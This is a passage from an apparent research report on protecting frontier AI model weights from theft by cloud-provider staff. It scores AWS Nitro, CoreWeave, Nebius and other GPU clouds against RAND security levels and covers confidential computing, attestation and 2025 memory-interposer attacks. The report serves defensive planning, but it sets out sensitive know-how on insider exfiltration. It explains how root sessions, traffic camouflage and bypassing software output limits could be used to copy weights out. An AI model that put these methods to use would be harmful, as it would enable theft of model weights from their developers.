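Validating AWS's security would be the hardest of the three. NCC Group's review is a good start, but it didn't include simulated attacks of the kind RAND expects at SL3. Redford and Kuan report that AWS's internal teams run simulated attacks to test its monitoring. A developer would want its own testers to run attacks starting from an administrator's account, and perhaps from a release engineer's, but only a very large customer could hope to negotiate that.

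### What SL4 and SL5 would take

At SL4, the missing measures concern the building and its connections to the outside world. AWS sells a version of Nitro, called Outposts, that runs in a customer's own facility, with an extra security key protecting the firmware drive. Nitro's protections don't require an AWS building, so a developer could in principle put this hardware in a separate room. But if AWS's technicians repaired it, a third party would be entering the protected setup, which RAND forbids. The developer would need permission and training to do the repairs itself.

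The output limit would need new hardware, because RAND wants the connections out of an SL4 setup to go through hardware that can't run arbitrary code, and AWS can update the software on its Nitro Cards. All of a server's network traffic already passes through the cards, so they could probably count how much data leaves. A limit there would slow down an outside thief or a dishonest employee of the developer, but it wouldn't stop an AWS engineer who could change the cards' software.

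SL5 rules out general-purpose servers unless they are on a completely isolated network. A virtual machine on Nitro can send anything in its memory wherever its owner chooses, which is what most customers want.

### The score for Google and Microsoft

Google's and Microsoft's ordinary hosts score lower than Nitro at SL3 because some of the companies' staff can access them. Both companies could pass under the loosest reading of SL3, which requires only comparable security overall, but a host fails the two stricter readings if staff can open a shell on it while the weights are in memory.

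Google could close most of the gap if its hosts erased customers' data before opening a shell and it required a second person for every lockout key and emergency release. Microsoft would first have to say what its engineers can reach on an accelerator host. Based on what the two companies have published, a developer that takes the stricter view of SL3 should treat their ordinary hosts as suitable only for SL2, unless it adds encryption that the host's administrators can't bypass.

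## GPU clouds whose staff hold root

CoreWeave, a leading GPU cloud, says its staff may log in to a customer's physical servers with an account that can act as root. On the stricter readings of SL3, a developer that keeps its weights on such servers can reach only SL2, and the same is true of Google's and Microsoft's ordinary hosts. But GPU clouds differ in how they divide control with customers, and a customer large enough to have a site built for it may be able to keep the provider's staff out.

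Frontier developers rely heavily on these companies. *CoreWeave*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts OpenAI's commitments to CoreWeave at $22.4 billion over three deals, mainly for training. Hyperscalers rent from GPU clouds too. *Nebius*, also by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reports that Microsoft signed a five-year, $17.4 billion deal for capacity at a Nebius data center in New Jersey. A developer that rents from a hyperscaler should therefore ask whether another company owns the servers and employs the technicians.

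### Who controls what in three kinds of rental

A developer that rents a whole server gets root on the machine's only operating system. At the GPU cloud TensorWave, for example, the server arrives with Ubuntu installed, and every SSH key the customer supplied gives root access, according to TensorWave's *Bare Metal Quickstart*. The provider keeps control of the baseboard management controller and the system that installs software on its machines. Its staff don't need an account on the running server, though the developer should check that the installed system doesn't include one for them.

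A dishonest employee could still use the controller to start the server from an altered disk image. The restart would normally clear the weights from memory, so the employee would have to wait for the developer to load them again. The developer could also see the unplanned restart, but might not investigate because servers in GPU clusters fail so often.

In a managed cluster, the provider also administers the operating system, and the developer typically works through Kubernetes, a program that distributes software across many machines. CoreWeave's main service works this way. Customers have privileged access to Kubernetes and their own dedicated hardware, but the provider's staff can get root on the machines that run the model.

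A developer that rents virtual machines has root inside them, while the provider has root on the host underneath. Nebius uses this design even for customers that rent all eight GPUs in a server. According to Nanos and colleagues, the virtual machines run on a Kubernetes cluster that the customer can access, which Nebius manages from another cluster that only Nebius can access. Crusoe, another GPU cloud, builds all its infrastructure with virtual machines, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*.

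One company may offer more than one of these arrangements. CoreWeave also rents bare servers without managed scheduling software, and Nebius provides bare metal to very large customers who insist on it and sign long contracts. A developer therefore has to score its own contract rather than the company.

### What CoreWeave's staff can reach

CoreWeave says it manages everything up to a working server with its GPUs, drivers and network. This includes the operating system image and the Kubernetes control plane, the software that decides what runs on each machine. Customers choose when to install a new image, but CoreWeave moves them off end-of-life versions. CoreWeave also says it accesses customer data "only as needed for critical operations". This policy restricts when staff may access the data, and implies that they sometimes can.

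According to CoreWeave's *Support access management*, staff connect to the physical servers over SSH to diagnose network faults and repair Kubernetes components, usually with an account that can run commands as root. Staff keep this access partly because servers fail and need repair. Nanos and colleagues cite 419 server failures in 54 days when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs.

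Staff can also request one of two roles in the customer's Kubernetes cluster. CoreWeave says one role lets staff read most settings but not stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, while the other gives them full access. Full access usually gives them root on the servers too, because Kubernetes can start a program with complete control of the machine it runs on. A developer should avoid keeping the key to its weights among the cluster's secrets.

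CoreWeave lets customers approve each staff request for access, but they have to ask for this feature. An employee must then state a reason and the access needed, and the customer's designated approver must agree within two hours. The access ends after eight hours. Without the feature, customers depend on CoreWeave's internal rules, which allow only authorized staff to access the infrastructure and limit that access to their role and needs.

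The approval system restricts staff access, but it has three weaknesses for a developer worried about theft. First, one approver is enough, so a dishonest engineer has to deceive only one person. Second, that person may be tired or in a hurry, because CoreWeave expects customers to watch for requests at all hours and doesn't count time spent waiting for approval as downtime under its service guarantee. Third, CoreWeave asks for written approval by Slack or email if the approval system breaks down and it needs immediate access, so staff must have a way in that doesn't depend on the system. Even this fallback is stricter than Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, which doesn't send the customer a request in an emergency.

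An engineer could also use a root session to leave behind a program that copies the weights later, or another account. CoreWeave sends customers a live record of who requested and approved access, so a developer can know at once that someone is on a server. The session log records the commands that person runs, but CoreWeave takes 24 hours to supply it on request.

By default, CoreWeave's clusters include CrowdStrike, a third-party security product that monitors machines for attacks. Such products normally run with high privileges, and RAND counts security tool providers among the vendors with access to information. A developer should ask whether the product can read memory on the servers that hold weights, and who can send it commands. Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave also governs staff access partly through rules in Okta, an outside identity service. RAND cites a 2022 attack in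 which the Lapsus$ group got into Okta through one of its vendors and reached 366 companies.

### What Nebius, Crusoe, Oracle and Lambda disclose

Nebius has published less about logins to its hosts. On an older, undated page, it says staff need approval from its security department to access production systems. They must use a hardware token and connect through a single guarded entry server, which logs and saves every session. These measures make it hard for an outsider to steal an employee's credentials. Nebius reviews staff permissions every six months, which suggests that employees hold them for long periods. Nebius doesn't say on that page what an engineer can do on a host once connected, or whether the customer has any part in approving it.

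Nebius' *Security you can rely on*, a more recent overview, describes in some detail how the company separates customers from one another but doesn't mention staff access to hosts. It also says customers can choose between encrypted storage and faster unencrypted storage. A developer should choose encrypted storage, because RAND requires it even at SL1.

Nebius' *Data Processing Agreement* places everyone Nebius authorizes to process customers' personal data, including subcontractors, under a strict duty of confidentiality. Nebius may also process a limited amount of data outside the customer's chosen region when maintenance or support requires it, which could matter to a developer that wants to know which countries the support staff work in. But the duties concern personal data, which may not include model weights, so a developer would need a separate clause to cover the weights.

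Under Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Crusoe is responsible for the infrastructure and the Kubernetes control plane, and the customer is responsible for its own workloads. Several GPU clouds publish a similar division. This division doesn't establish whether a provider's staff can log in to its hosts. AWS, for example, is responsible for hosts on which its staff have no login. Because Crusoe uses virtual machines, anyone with root on its hosts could read a customer's main memory. A customer would have to ask Crusoe how many people have such access and who approves it.

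Oracle is a large general cloud company that also supplies AI accelerators. Under Oracle's *Support and Shared Responsibilities*, customers of its Kubernetes service decide when to start a control plane upgrade, and Oracle carries it out. Oracle therefore needs some control over those machines, though automated tools may do the work. Oracle has a feature, similar to CoreWeave's approval system, that lets some customers control when staff open a shell, but it doesn't apply to automated tools.

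Lambda, a direct competitor of CoreWeave, doesn't appear to have published a comparable account of what its staff can access. Until Lambda shows otherwise, a cautious developer would assume that its staff can get root on its hosts. Its actual practice could be better or worse than CoreWeave's.

### Network cards with their own processors

AWS manages its Nitro hosts through separate cards, so it doesn't need a login on the hosts themselves. Some GPU clouds use similar hardware. CoreWeave fits its servers with Nvidia BlueField cards, which have their own processors and run their own copy of Linux. CoreWeave says the cards handle firewalls and routing, and start the server over the network. Nimbus, CoreWeave's control software on the card, also checks that the server has joined the right customer's cluster. CoreWeave applies this separation to "supported Nodes", so a developer should check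 that its own servers are among them.

The cards move control of the network off the host, but they leave it with the provider. In its deployment guide, NVIDIA treats the host as untrusted and the card as a barrier between the host and the data center's network. NVIDIA also says customers can't bypass or alter the policies on its newer cards. The cards' main purpose is to protect the provider and its other customers from someone with root on a rented server.

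Such a card could limit outgoing data, and root on the host wouldn't be enough to remove the limit. The limit would constrain a dishonest employee of the developer, or a support engineer with access only to the host, but not the staff who program the cards. CoreWeave's cards could also make it easier to manage servers without logging in, but its staff still log in.

The management controllers raise a similar issue. Nanos and colleagues, whose review draws partly on CoreWeave's own material, say CoreWeave blocks connections from the host to the controller and keeps the controllers on an isolated network. Some other GPU clouds give customers direct access to the controllers. CoreWeave's approach protects better against a malicious customer, but the company's own control systems can still reach every controller.

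### How long a copy takes

At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years. An unrestricted link of 100 gigabits a second would move the same terabyte in 80 seconds.

A real theft would take longer, because the thief would have to collect the weights from several accelerators or find the file they came from, and would need somewhere to send a terabyte. But speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, since copying a terabyte within one of CoreWeave's eight-hour sessions would take only about 280 megabits a second, less than 0.3 per cent of the link's capacity. The copy would be complete well before CoreWeave's own 24-hour deadline for supplying the session log.

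Copying inside the data center may also look normal. Services that run models can suddenly load huge weight files onto many machines at once. Nanos and colleagues cite tests in which CoreWeave's storage cache delivered more than 7 gigabytes a second to each GPU. A thief could hide among this traffic while copying the weights to another machine, then send them out of the building slowly. A developer is more likely to notice the theft where data leaves the site.

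Anyone with root on a host can bypass any software limit on that host. A program that enforces a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour can restrict only the data that passes through it. Someone with root can stop the program, change its setting, or read the weights from memory and send them by another route. The limit has to be enforced on hardware that the person can't administer.

### The score for each arrangement

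The table applies the fifteen provider-access items to a rental at a shared site on standard terms. It uses the stricter readings of SL3, which require that provider staff be unable to read the weights directly.

| Item | Whole server, customer has root | Cluster that the provider administers | Virtual machines on the provider's hypervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guards and two barriers (SL1, SL3) | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |
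| 2. Provider reviewed (SL2) | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |
| 3. Dedicated network (SL3) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 4. Unshared machines (SL3) | Can pass, with separate hardware for keys | Can pass, with separate hardware for keys | Can pass, if the customer also takes whole machines |
| 5. No third-party access (SL3) | Fails, through the controller and installation system | Fails | Fails |
| 6. No direct reading of weights (SL3) | Fails if staff can load their own disk image or firmware | Fails, because staff can open a root shell | Fails, because root on the host can read memory |
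| 7. Caps on people (SL3) | Undecided; depends on who can use the controller | Undecided; depends on who can get root | Undecided; depends on who can get root |
| 8. No persistent access (SL3) | Undecided | Can pass, if access expires | Undecided |
| 9. Two people approve every change (SL3) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 10. Provider's security validated (SL3) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
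| 11. Separate room, no third parties (SL4) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 12. Confidential computing (SL4) | Fails unless added | Fails unless added | Fails unless added |
| 13. Hardware limit on output (SL4) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 14. Isolated network or sealed device (SL5) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 15. No lone work, no emergency route to keys (SL5) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Items 5 and 6 can't pass while staff hold root on a machine with decrypted weights. The other SL3 items are less clear-cut. A provider could meet the cap on people by letting only a few named engineers get root, and CoreWeave's eight-hour limit fits RAND's rule against persistent access if nobody leaves a program behind. Nanos and colleagues say CoreWeave runs automated security scans on all code changes, but a scan doesn't count as the second person's approval that item 9 requires.

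Root also lets staff bypass both the approvals that RAND requires for each copy of the weights and any security layers that run on the same host.

All three arrangements therefore support SL2, which isn't meant to stop insiders, but none supports SL3. A well-run GPU cloud could meet the loosest reading of SL3, which requires only security comparable to the developer's own. It would still need a dedicated network, and the developer would have to validate the cloud's security.

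The arrangements differ more in how easily a developer could improve them. On a whole server, the provider has to restrict only the controller and the installation system. In a managed cluster, it could refuse staff a shell until the server has erased the weights. Virtual machines are the hardest to improve because the provider would have to redesign its hosts to work without a login, as AWS did over several years.

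### Why audits and certificates don't change the score

GPU clouds often answer security questions with certificates. Nebius lists ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II. According to Nebius' *SOC 2*, an outside firm examines how well the company designed its controls and whether they worked over a set period. Customers can read the report if they sign a confidentiality agreement.

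Such an audit can be valuable for testing a provider's claim that every root login needs approval, because the auditor can check a sample of logins. But the audit tests only the approval process, so a provider can pass while every engineer keeps root access. The US Department of Defense notes that many cloud providers commit to accessing customer resources only in specific circumstances, often with the customer's consent or notification. An auditor can confirm that a provider keeps such a commitment without showing that its staff are unable to break it.

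The certificates are useful evidence for items 1, 2 and, in part, 10, but they can't make items 5 or 6 pass. For item 10, RAND expects a test by an elite outside team that starts with an insider's access, and a developer would have to negotiate one. Nebius lets customers send an independent auditor once a year, during business hours and with 30 days' notice. That audit checks Nebius's duties on personal data and doesn't simulate a surprise attack by someone with an administrator's account.

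### A site built for one customer

A GPU cloud may have an advantage at SL4, where RAND wants weights in a physically separate setup and doubts that standard clouds can provide one. Some GPU clouds rent whole data centers to one customer, so no other customer's machines share the rooms and the developer can arrange the network around its own needs. An ordinary AWS region offers neither this separation nor this control over the network, however well AWS restricts its staff.

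| Item | Nitro in a shared AWS region | Single-customer site, staff hold root | Single-customer site, staff access negotiated away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Dedicated network (SL3) | Fails | Can pass | Can pass |
| 4. Unshared machines (SL3) | Fails by default | Can pass | Can pass |
| 5 and 6. Provider staff can't read the weights (SL3) | Passes | Fails | Can pass |
| 11. Separate room, no third parties (SL4) | Fails | Fails, because of the staff | Can pass, if the developer's own people do the work inside |

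A large customer may be able to negotiate the change. Nanos and colleagues say CoreWeave already gives very large customers access to the management controllers of their own servers, and Nebius makes an exception to its use of virtual machines for such customers. A customer the size of Meta, whose deal with CoreWeave is worth $14.2 billion over six years, can reasonably ask for terms that a start-up renting a few servers couldn't get.

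The most important contract term would be that no provider employee can open a shell on a server while it holds weights or keys. The server would have to erase them before an employee could open a shell, and restart from a clean, verified image before receiving them again. CoreWeave can already do much of this, since it automatically takes faulty servers out of service and restarts repaired ones from a clean state over the network. But when CoreWeave first marks a server as unhealthy, it only stops sending it new work. A model already running there might stay in memory, so the contract would have to require the erasure explicitly.

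The developer would also need to control the management controllers, the network cards and the installation system. If the provider kept control of any of these, its staff could use it to restore the login. The provider could still supply the building, power, cooling and hardware, but its technicians would hand over replacement parts at the door.

This would be expensive, because the developer would have to do much of the repair and monitoring itself. Nanos and colleagues estimate that CoreWeave can charge 10 to 15 per cent more than its direct competitors. They say its monitoring and health checks are the main topic of discussion when large customers question that premium. A developer that shut out CoreWeave's staff would give up part of the service it was paying for.

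A separate building wouldn't be enough for SL4 either, because the site would also need confidential computing and a hardware limit on outgoing data. The limit would cause fewer problems at a site used only for training, which doesn't serve public queries. But if the developer wants to run the model elsewhere, the finished weights still have to leave the site at least once, and they are then no more secure than the site that receives them.

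## Encrypting weights against the owner of the machine

A GPU cloud can reach SL3 while its staff keep root access. Confidential computing encrypts a customer's work with keys that the host's software never receives, so an administrator who controls the host still can't read the weights. On the stricter readings of SL3, confidential computing could raise the cloud from SL2 to SL3 if the developer also arranged a dedicated network, unshared machines and a hands-on inspection. It wouldn't be enough for SL4, partly because chip makers don't promise protection against people who tamper with the hardware.

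### How the key reaches the accelerator

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the process for two generations of NVIDIA accelerator. An earlier NVIDIA paper, from 2023, gives more detail for the H100, a Hopper chip. The process has five steps:

1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine on a processor that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.
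2. The provider switches the GPU into confidential mode and resets it. The reset locks the GPU's memory until the firmware has wiped it, and a firewall on the chip then blocks outside access. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The GPU's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret key with the GPU's firmware. The two then encrypt the data they exchange. The data pass through a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer, which the host can read, but there they are always encrypted.
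4. The processor and the GPU each produce signed evidence of what they are and what they are running. The GPU signs with a private key that NVIDIA burned into the chip at the factory, keeping no copy. Each request for evidence includes a fresh random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The developer's key server checks the evidence and, if it is correct, sends the virtual machine the key to the weights. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

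*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's, because the weights and the driver are in the CPU's memory first. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), an untrusted hypervisor can read the data passing between the CPU and the GPU if the GPU's confidential mode is off.

### What an operator with root can still see and do

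An administrator who copies the virtual machine's memory gets only encrypted data. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that in confidential mode the GPU blocks every path from the baseboard management controller to customer data and reports only the card's health. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing.

The administrator can still watch how much data moves. They can also cut the network, disconnect the power or refuse to start the machine, because NVIDIA leaves denial of service out of its threat model. The host also controls whether the GPU is in confidential mode, but changing the mode requires a reset, which wipes the weights. The key server should then refuse to send the key again.

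The encryption keeps out the host, but not anyone who can log in to the virtual machine. CoreWeave supplies and administers the operating system on its managed servers. If it did the same inside a confidential virtual machine, its staff could read the weights there as easily as before. The developer therefore has to supply its own system image, leave out the provider's support account, and stop the provider's Kubernetes control plane from starting programs inside the protected area.

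The provider's engineers would also be less able to help when a job ran slowly or failed, because the performance counters would be off and they could not see into the customer's system.

### Large models and training runs

A frontier model takes up several GPUs, so the protection has to cover the links between them. One confidential virtual machine can use eight NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) adds that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory. That memory is hard to tap because it is in the same package as the chip.

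Blackwell encrypts the links among up to eight GPUs. As recently as August 2025, release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed confidential mode on the B200, a Blackwell chip, only for a single GPU. The next generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. NVIDIA says this rack is in full production.

Large training runs are harder to protect. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through network cards that can read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to go through the processors of both servers. They didn't measure the slowdown, but it could be large, because the GPUs in a training run exchange data constantly, and even the 16,000 GPUs that Meta used for Llama 3 would fill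 about 220 of the new racks.

A newer standard, TDISP, would let a virtual machine admit a GPU and a network card directly into its protected area. The processor and both devices would have to support it, and Asad and Grunseid say this support had not yet shipped for the system they tested. For now, confidential computing suits a model that runs within one server or rack much better than a training run across thousands.

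For developers that use several kinds of chip, encrypting the weights on NVIDIA's GPUs does little good if a thief can copy them from another chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the newsletter writer elsiejang1, points out that Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that Google's didn't yet support confidential computing.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. Their employer, Confidential.ai, has an interest in a low overhead figure, but they also published the unfavourable results.

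| Job | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with updated software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Running a model on one GPU, with standard software | 34–39% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large loss with standard software has two main causes. Confidential mode makes the GPU wait while each new token is copied back to the processor, whereas ordinary servers compute the next step during the copy. It also adds about 12 microseconds to every command that the processor sends to the GPU. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands per step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Software that bundles the commands and does the copying in the background avoids most of the loss.

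Encrypting the traffic between GPUs also takes time, and software can't remove this delay. The delay is greatest while the model reads a prompt, so it affects short answers most. With eight GPUs, performance fell by about 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens and 1 per cent for answers of 2,048 tokens. Training involves more of this traffic, and in one run with lower-precision arithmetic each step took 24 per cent longer.

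NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98 per cent of normal speed with the protection on. Its table for the newer B300 shows losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent. A developer that runs a public service therefore has little reason to reject the protection over speed, though it may have to update its software first. None of these tests examined whether the protection works.

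### RAND's three conditions

The experts whom RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing would be a major improvement for weight security. For SL4, RAND sets three conditions:

1. The protected area resists physical attacks.
2. A key generated inside the protected area, and stored nowhere else, encrypts the weights.
3. The protected area runs only audited, signed code chosen in advance, and this code can output nothing except the model's response.

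Current products fail the first condition. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs didn't protect against physical attacks. NVIDIA's 2025 paper still covers only "basic" physical attacks and excludes "sophisticated" ones, without specifying the exact boundary. NVIDIA's design also relies on AMD or Intel processors, and both companies exclude physical attacks on those processors' memory.

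The usual procedure doesn't meet the second condition either, because the developer's server supplies the key to the weights and keeps a copy. The hardware would allow a stricter procedure, in which the virtual machine would generate its own key pair and include the public key in its attestation. The developer's secure training site would then encrypt a copy of the weights for that machine alone. The private key would disappear when the machine shut down, so every restart would require a new encrypted copy. A developer might argue that a key server achieves the same purpose if it also runs in a protected area and nobody can read the keys from it.

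The third condition depends mostly on the developer's software. Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether the code is safe. NVIDIA advertises that customers can move existing programs into the protected area unchanged, which is convenient but unlikely to satisfy RAND. An ordinary Linux system running popular AI software could pass attestation and still let one of the developer's engineers send the weights anywhere. RAND doubts that popular machine learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so much other code.

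NVIDIA signs all of the GPU's firmware, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that a lack of transparency makes the protection hard for outsiders to evaluate. RAND requires a source-code audit of all hardware at SL4 and calls GPUs and network cards "a particularly large gap".

| RAND's condition | NVIDIA's GPUs | Intel's and AMD's processors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists physical attacks | Only "basic" ones | Exclude attacks that tap the memory | Not met |
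| The key exists only inside | Possible, but not the usual procedure | Possible, but not the usual procedure | Depends on the developer |
| Only audited code that outputs nothing but responses | Signed firmware, which outsiders find hard to evaluate | Attest the software but don't restrict what it does | Depends on the developer, and on an audit of the firmware |

### The memory attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers showed that the exclusion of physical attacks matters in practice. They placed a device called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing between them. The processor's memory encryption can turn the same data into the same encrypted text each time, so repeated patterns can reveal the underlying data.

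The first two of these attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended the method to DDR5, the type in current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted private signing keys from widely used encryption software, even with an AMD safeguard against reading encrypted memory turned on.

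The researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack also breaks GPU attestation because NVIDIA's GPUs rely on the processor's confidential virtual machine as their anchor of trust. For a developer, this could be worse than a leak from one server's memory, because a key server that accepted forged evidence could send the key to a machine with no protection.

The manufacturers didn't dispute the finding. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) said the research didn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel's list of the processors involved includes the Xeon 6 family, which Asad and Grunseid used in their speed tests.

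These replies leave a gap in the protection NVIDIA seeks. NVIDIA says it aims to prevent data leaks through devices attached to the memory or to the link with the GPU. It encrypts the link but relies on Intel or AMD to protect the main memory, and neither promises to do so against an interposer.

The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, which are likely to be expensive.

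### A technician beside the machine

Chip makers can reasonably exclude physical attacks if the customer trusts whoever guards the building. Many companies buy confidential computing to protect against other customers or hackers who break into the host, and those attackers can't touch the hardware. But when a developer wants protection from the provider's staff, that staff usually includes the guards and technicians. The developer is then using the chips to protect against the provider, even though the chip makers rely on the provider for physical security.

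Even so, the encryption greatly reduces the number of people who could steal the weights. Tapping the memory is much harder than using a root login, and few technicians could do it without expert help. Anyone who did would also leave behind a device that a guard might find.

RAND gives attackers below OC4 low scores for evading physical access controls, but these scores don't fully reflect the risk from technicians, because a technician with a work order doesn't need to evade the controls. A developer at SL3 should therefore take some precautions against technicians, and a developer at SL4 has to assume that a capable attacker can reach the hardware.

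Attestation can't detect an interposer that only records data, and it doesn't show where a machine is or who is standing next to it. But each GPU has a unique identity, so a developer can release keys only to GPUs it has inspected and installed in a guarded room. The developer can also withhold keys from any server that has restarted without explanation or been repaired, until someone it trusts has looked inside.

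At SL5, RAND calls for a tamperproof enclosure around the protected area. It asks for "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels, but RAND clearly intends the hardware itself to resist an expert who has it on a workbench.

### Two meanings of confidential computing

AWS and RAND use the term "confidential computing" differently. AWS says its confidential computing is "always on" for every Nitro server because its operators have no mechanism to access a customer's machine. RAND uses the term for a hardware-protected area with its own keys, which keeps out whoever controls the host.

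The industry's definition of confidential computing, which Nertney and Mandakolathur quote from the Confidential Computing Consortium, requires a "hardware-based attested" environment that prevents unauthorized access. AWS can point to its dedicated hardware and the attestation it offers customers, but the definition doesn't specify whether the owner of the hardware counts as unauthorized.

The important difference for weight security is that AWS's own release engineers could undo Nitro's protection, whereas on a server with encryption against the host, even a malicious hypervisor would see only encrypted data. To steal weights from such a server, a thief would need the chip maker's help, a flaw in the chip, or physical access.

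AWS also encrypts the memory of its newer servers. This makes it harder to read data from a stolen or tapped memory module, but doesn't by itself keep out the hypervisor, because the hypervisor normally reads memory through the processor that decrypts it. Some AWS machines can use AMD's SEV-SNP, which gives each virtual machine its own key. That brings the processor closer to what RAND means, but SEV-SNP alone doesn't cover the accelerators.

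It is clearer to say that Nitro removes operator access and to keep the term "confidential computing" for hardware that excludes the host's owner. The table applies this distinction to the provider-access items it affects.

| Item | Nitro hosts without a login | Encryption against a host whose staff hold root |
|---|---|---|
| 5. No third-party access | Passes | Passes |
| 6. No direct reading of weights | Passes for AWS staff | Passes for the provider's staff |
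| 7. Caps on people | Passes for administrators; some release engineers may count | Passes for administrators and for engineers who release host software |
| 8. No persistent access | Passes for AWS staff | Passes, because root no longer gives access to the weights |
| 9. Two people approve every change | Depends on AWS's release process | Depends on the developer's own software and the chip makers' firmware |
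| 12. Confidential computing | Fails | Partly met; fails on physical attacks |

Neither design reliably stops a technician who taps the hardware. Nitro fails item 12 because AWS controls the software that enforces the separation. This doesn't change Nitro's score at SL3, because RAND doesn't require confidential computing at that level.

### How far it would raise a GPU cloud's score

Virtual machines are the easiest kind of GPU rental to protect by encryption, because Intel's and AMD's technology works on them. They are also the hardest kind to protect by removing staff logins. A provider that already rents out virtual machines would need suitable processors and GPUs and a compatible hypervisor, but its staff could keep their logins.

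The table shows the effect for virtual machines at a shared site.

| Item | Staff hold root | Staff hold root, but the weights are encrypted against the host |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Dedicated network (SL3) | Fails | Fails, unless the developer arranges one |
| 4. Unshared machines (SL3) | Can pass | Can pass |
| 5 and 6. Provider staff can't read the weights (SL3) | Fail | Pass |
| 7 and 8. Caps on people, no persistent access (SL3) | Undecided | Pass for provider staff |
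| 9. Two people approve every change (SL3) | Undecided | Can pass |
| 10. Provider's security validated (SL3) | Undecided | Undecided |
| 11. Separate room, no third parties (SL4) | Fails | Fails |
| 12. Confidential computing (SL4) | Fails | Partly met |
| 13–15. Output limits, sealed devices, staffing rules (SL4, SL5) | Fail | Fail |

Encryption therefore changes the SL3 items that are hardest for a GPU cloud and leaves unchanged those that a developer can negotiate. It also makes item 10 easier to test, because the developer can give an outside team root access to the host and see whether they can obtain the weights.

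Google's and Microsoft's ordinary hosts would benefit in the same way. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that only those two companies had H100s with confidential mode in production. A developer that takes the strict view of SL3 could use these machines instead of the companies' ordinary hosts.

A shared site still couldn't reach SL4, because it has neither a separate room nor a hardware limit on output. At a site built for one customer, the developer could add both and have its own employees do the repairs. The main weakness in item 12 would then be that confidential computing doesn't resist physical attacks. RAND asks for it only "when available", and a guarded room that no outsider enters serves much the same purpose as tamper-resistant hardware. Such a site would have a reasonable claim to SL4 on the provider-access items if the software in the protected area could output only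 the model's responses.

### Who has to check the attestation

None of these improvements protects the weights from the provider if the provider itself checks the attestation. A provider that wanted to steal the weights could start an ordinary virtual machine and report that the machine had passed. The developer, or someone else independent of the provider, has to check the attestation before releasing the key.

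A developer can unknowingly rely on the host's owner to vouch for the host. NVIDIA's 2023 paper advises customers to carry out their own attestation and gives Microsoft's and Google's services as examples, but either company might also own the host. NVIDIA's remote attestation service is a better choice for the GPU, because the developer already has to trust NVIDIA's chip. For isolated sites, NVIDIA also plans for local checks, but warns that the local list of revoked certificates may be out of date.

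The key server has to be somewhere the provider's staff can't control, such as the developer's own premises. It should require evidence from both the processor and the GPU, since a genuine GPU could be attached to an unprotected virtual machine. It should also reject any GPU in development mode, which turns the performance counters back on.

Whoever decides which software the key server accepts could approve a version that exports the weights. At SL3, that decision needs two people, like any other change to sensitive code. NVIDIA says attestation is typically a one-time check at start-up, so the developer also has to decide how long a machine may run before it is attested again.

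A developer that says its weights are encrypted against the provider should be able to demonstrate it. An auditor could start a machine with confidential mode off, or with one altered file in its system image, and request the key from the key server. If the server sends the key, the provider's staff can get it too.

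## How much a state could still gain by recruiting or coercing provider staff

To steal weights by tapping a server's memory, a technician needs a recording device, a way to get the recording out of the building, and experts who can extract the weights from the recording. A technician acting alone is unlikely to have any of these. An intelligence service could supply all three and use money or threats to get the technician to take part.

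Removing staff access leaves a state with far fewer people worth recruiting, and most of them would need accomplices. Removing access offers little protection against a state that controls the provider, because the provider can change its own software. Encrypting the weights to protect them from the host makes attacks through changed software harder, but a provider under a government's control can also hand over the hardware.

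### Five ways to use people

Nevo and colleagues list five attack vectors that work through people, a category they call human intelligence. The table shows how feasible they rate each vector, on a scale of 1 to 5, for the three highest grades of attacker.

| Vector | What the attacker does | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | Pays or persuades someone with access to help | 4 | 4 | 5 |
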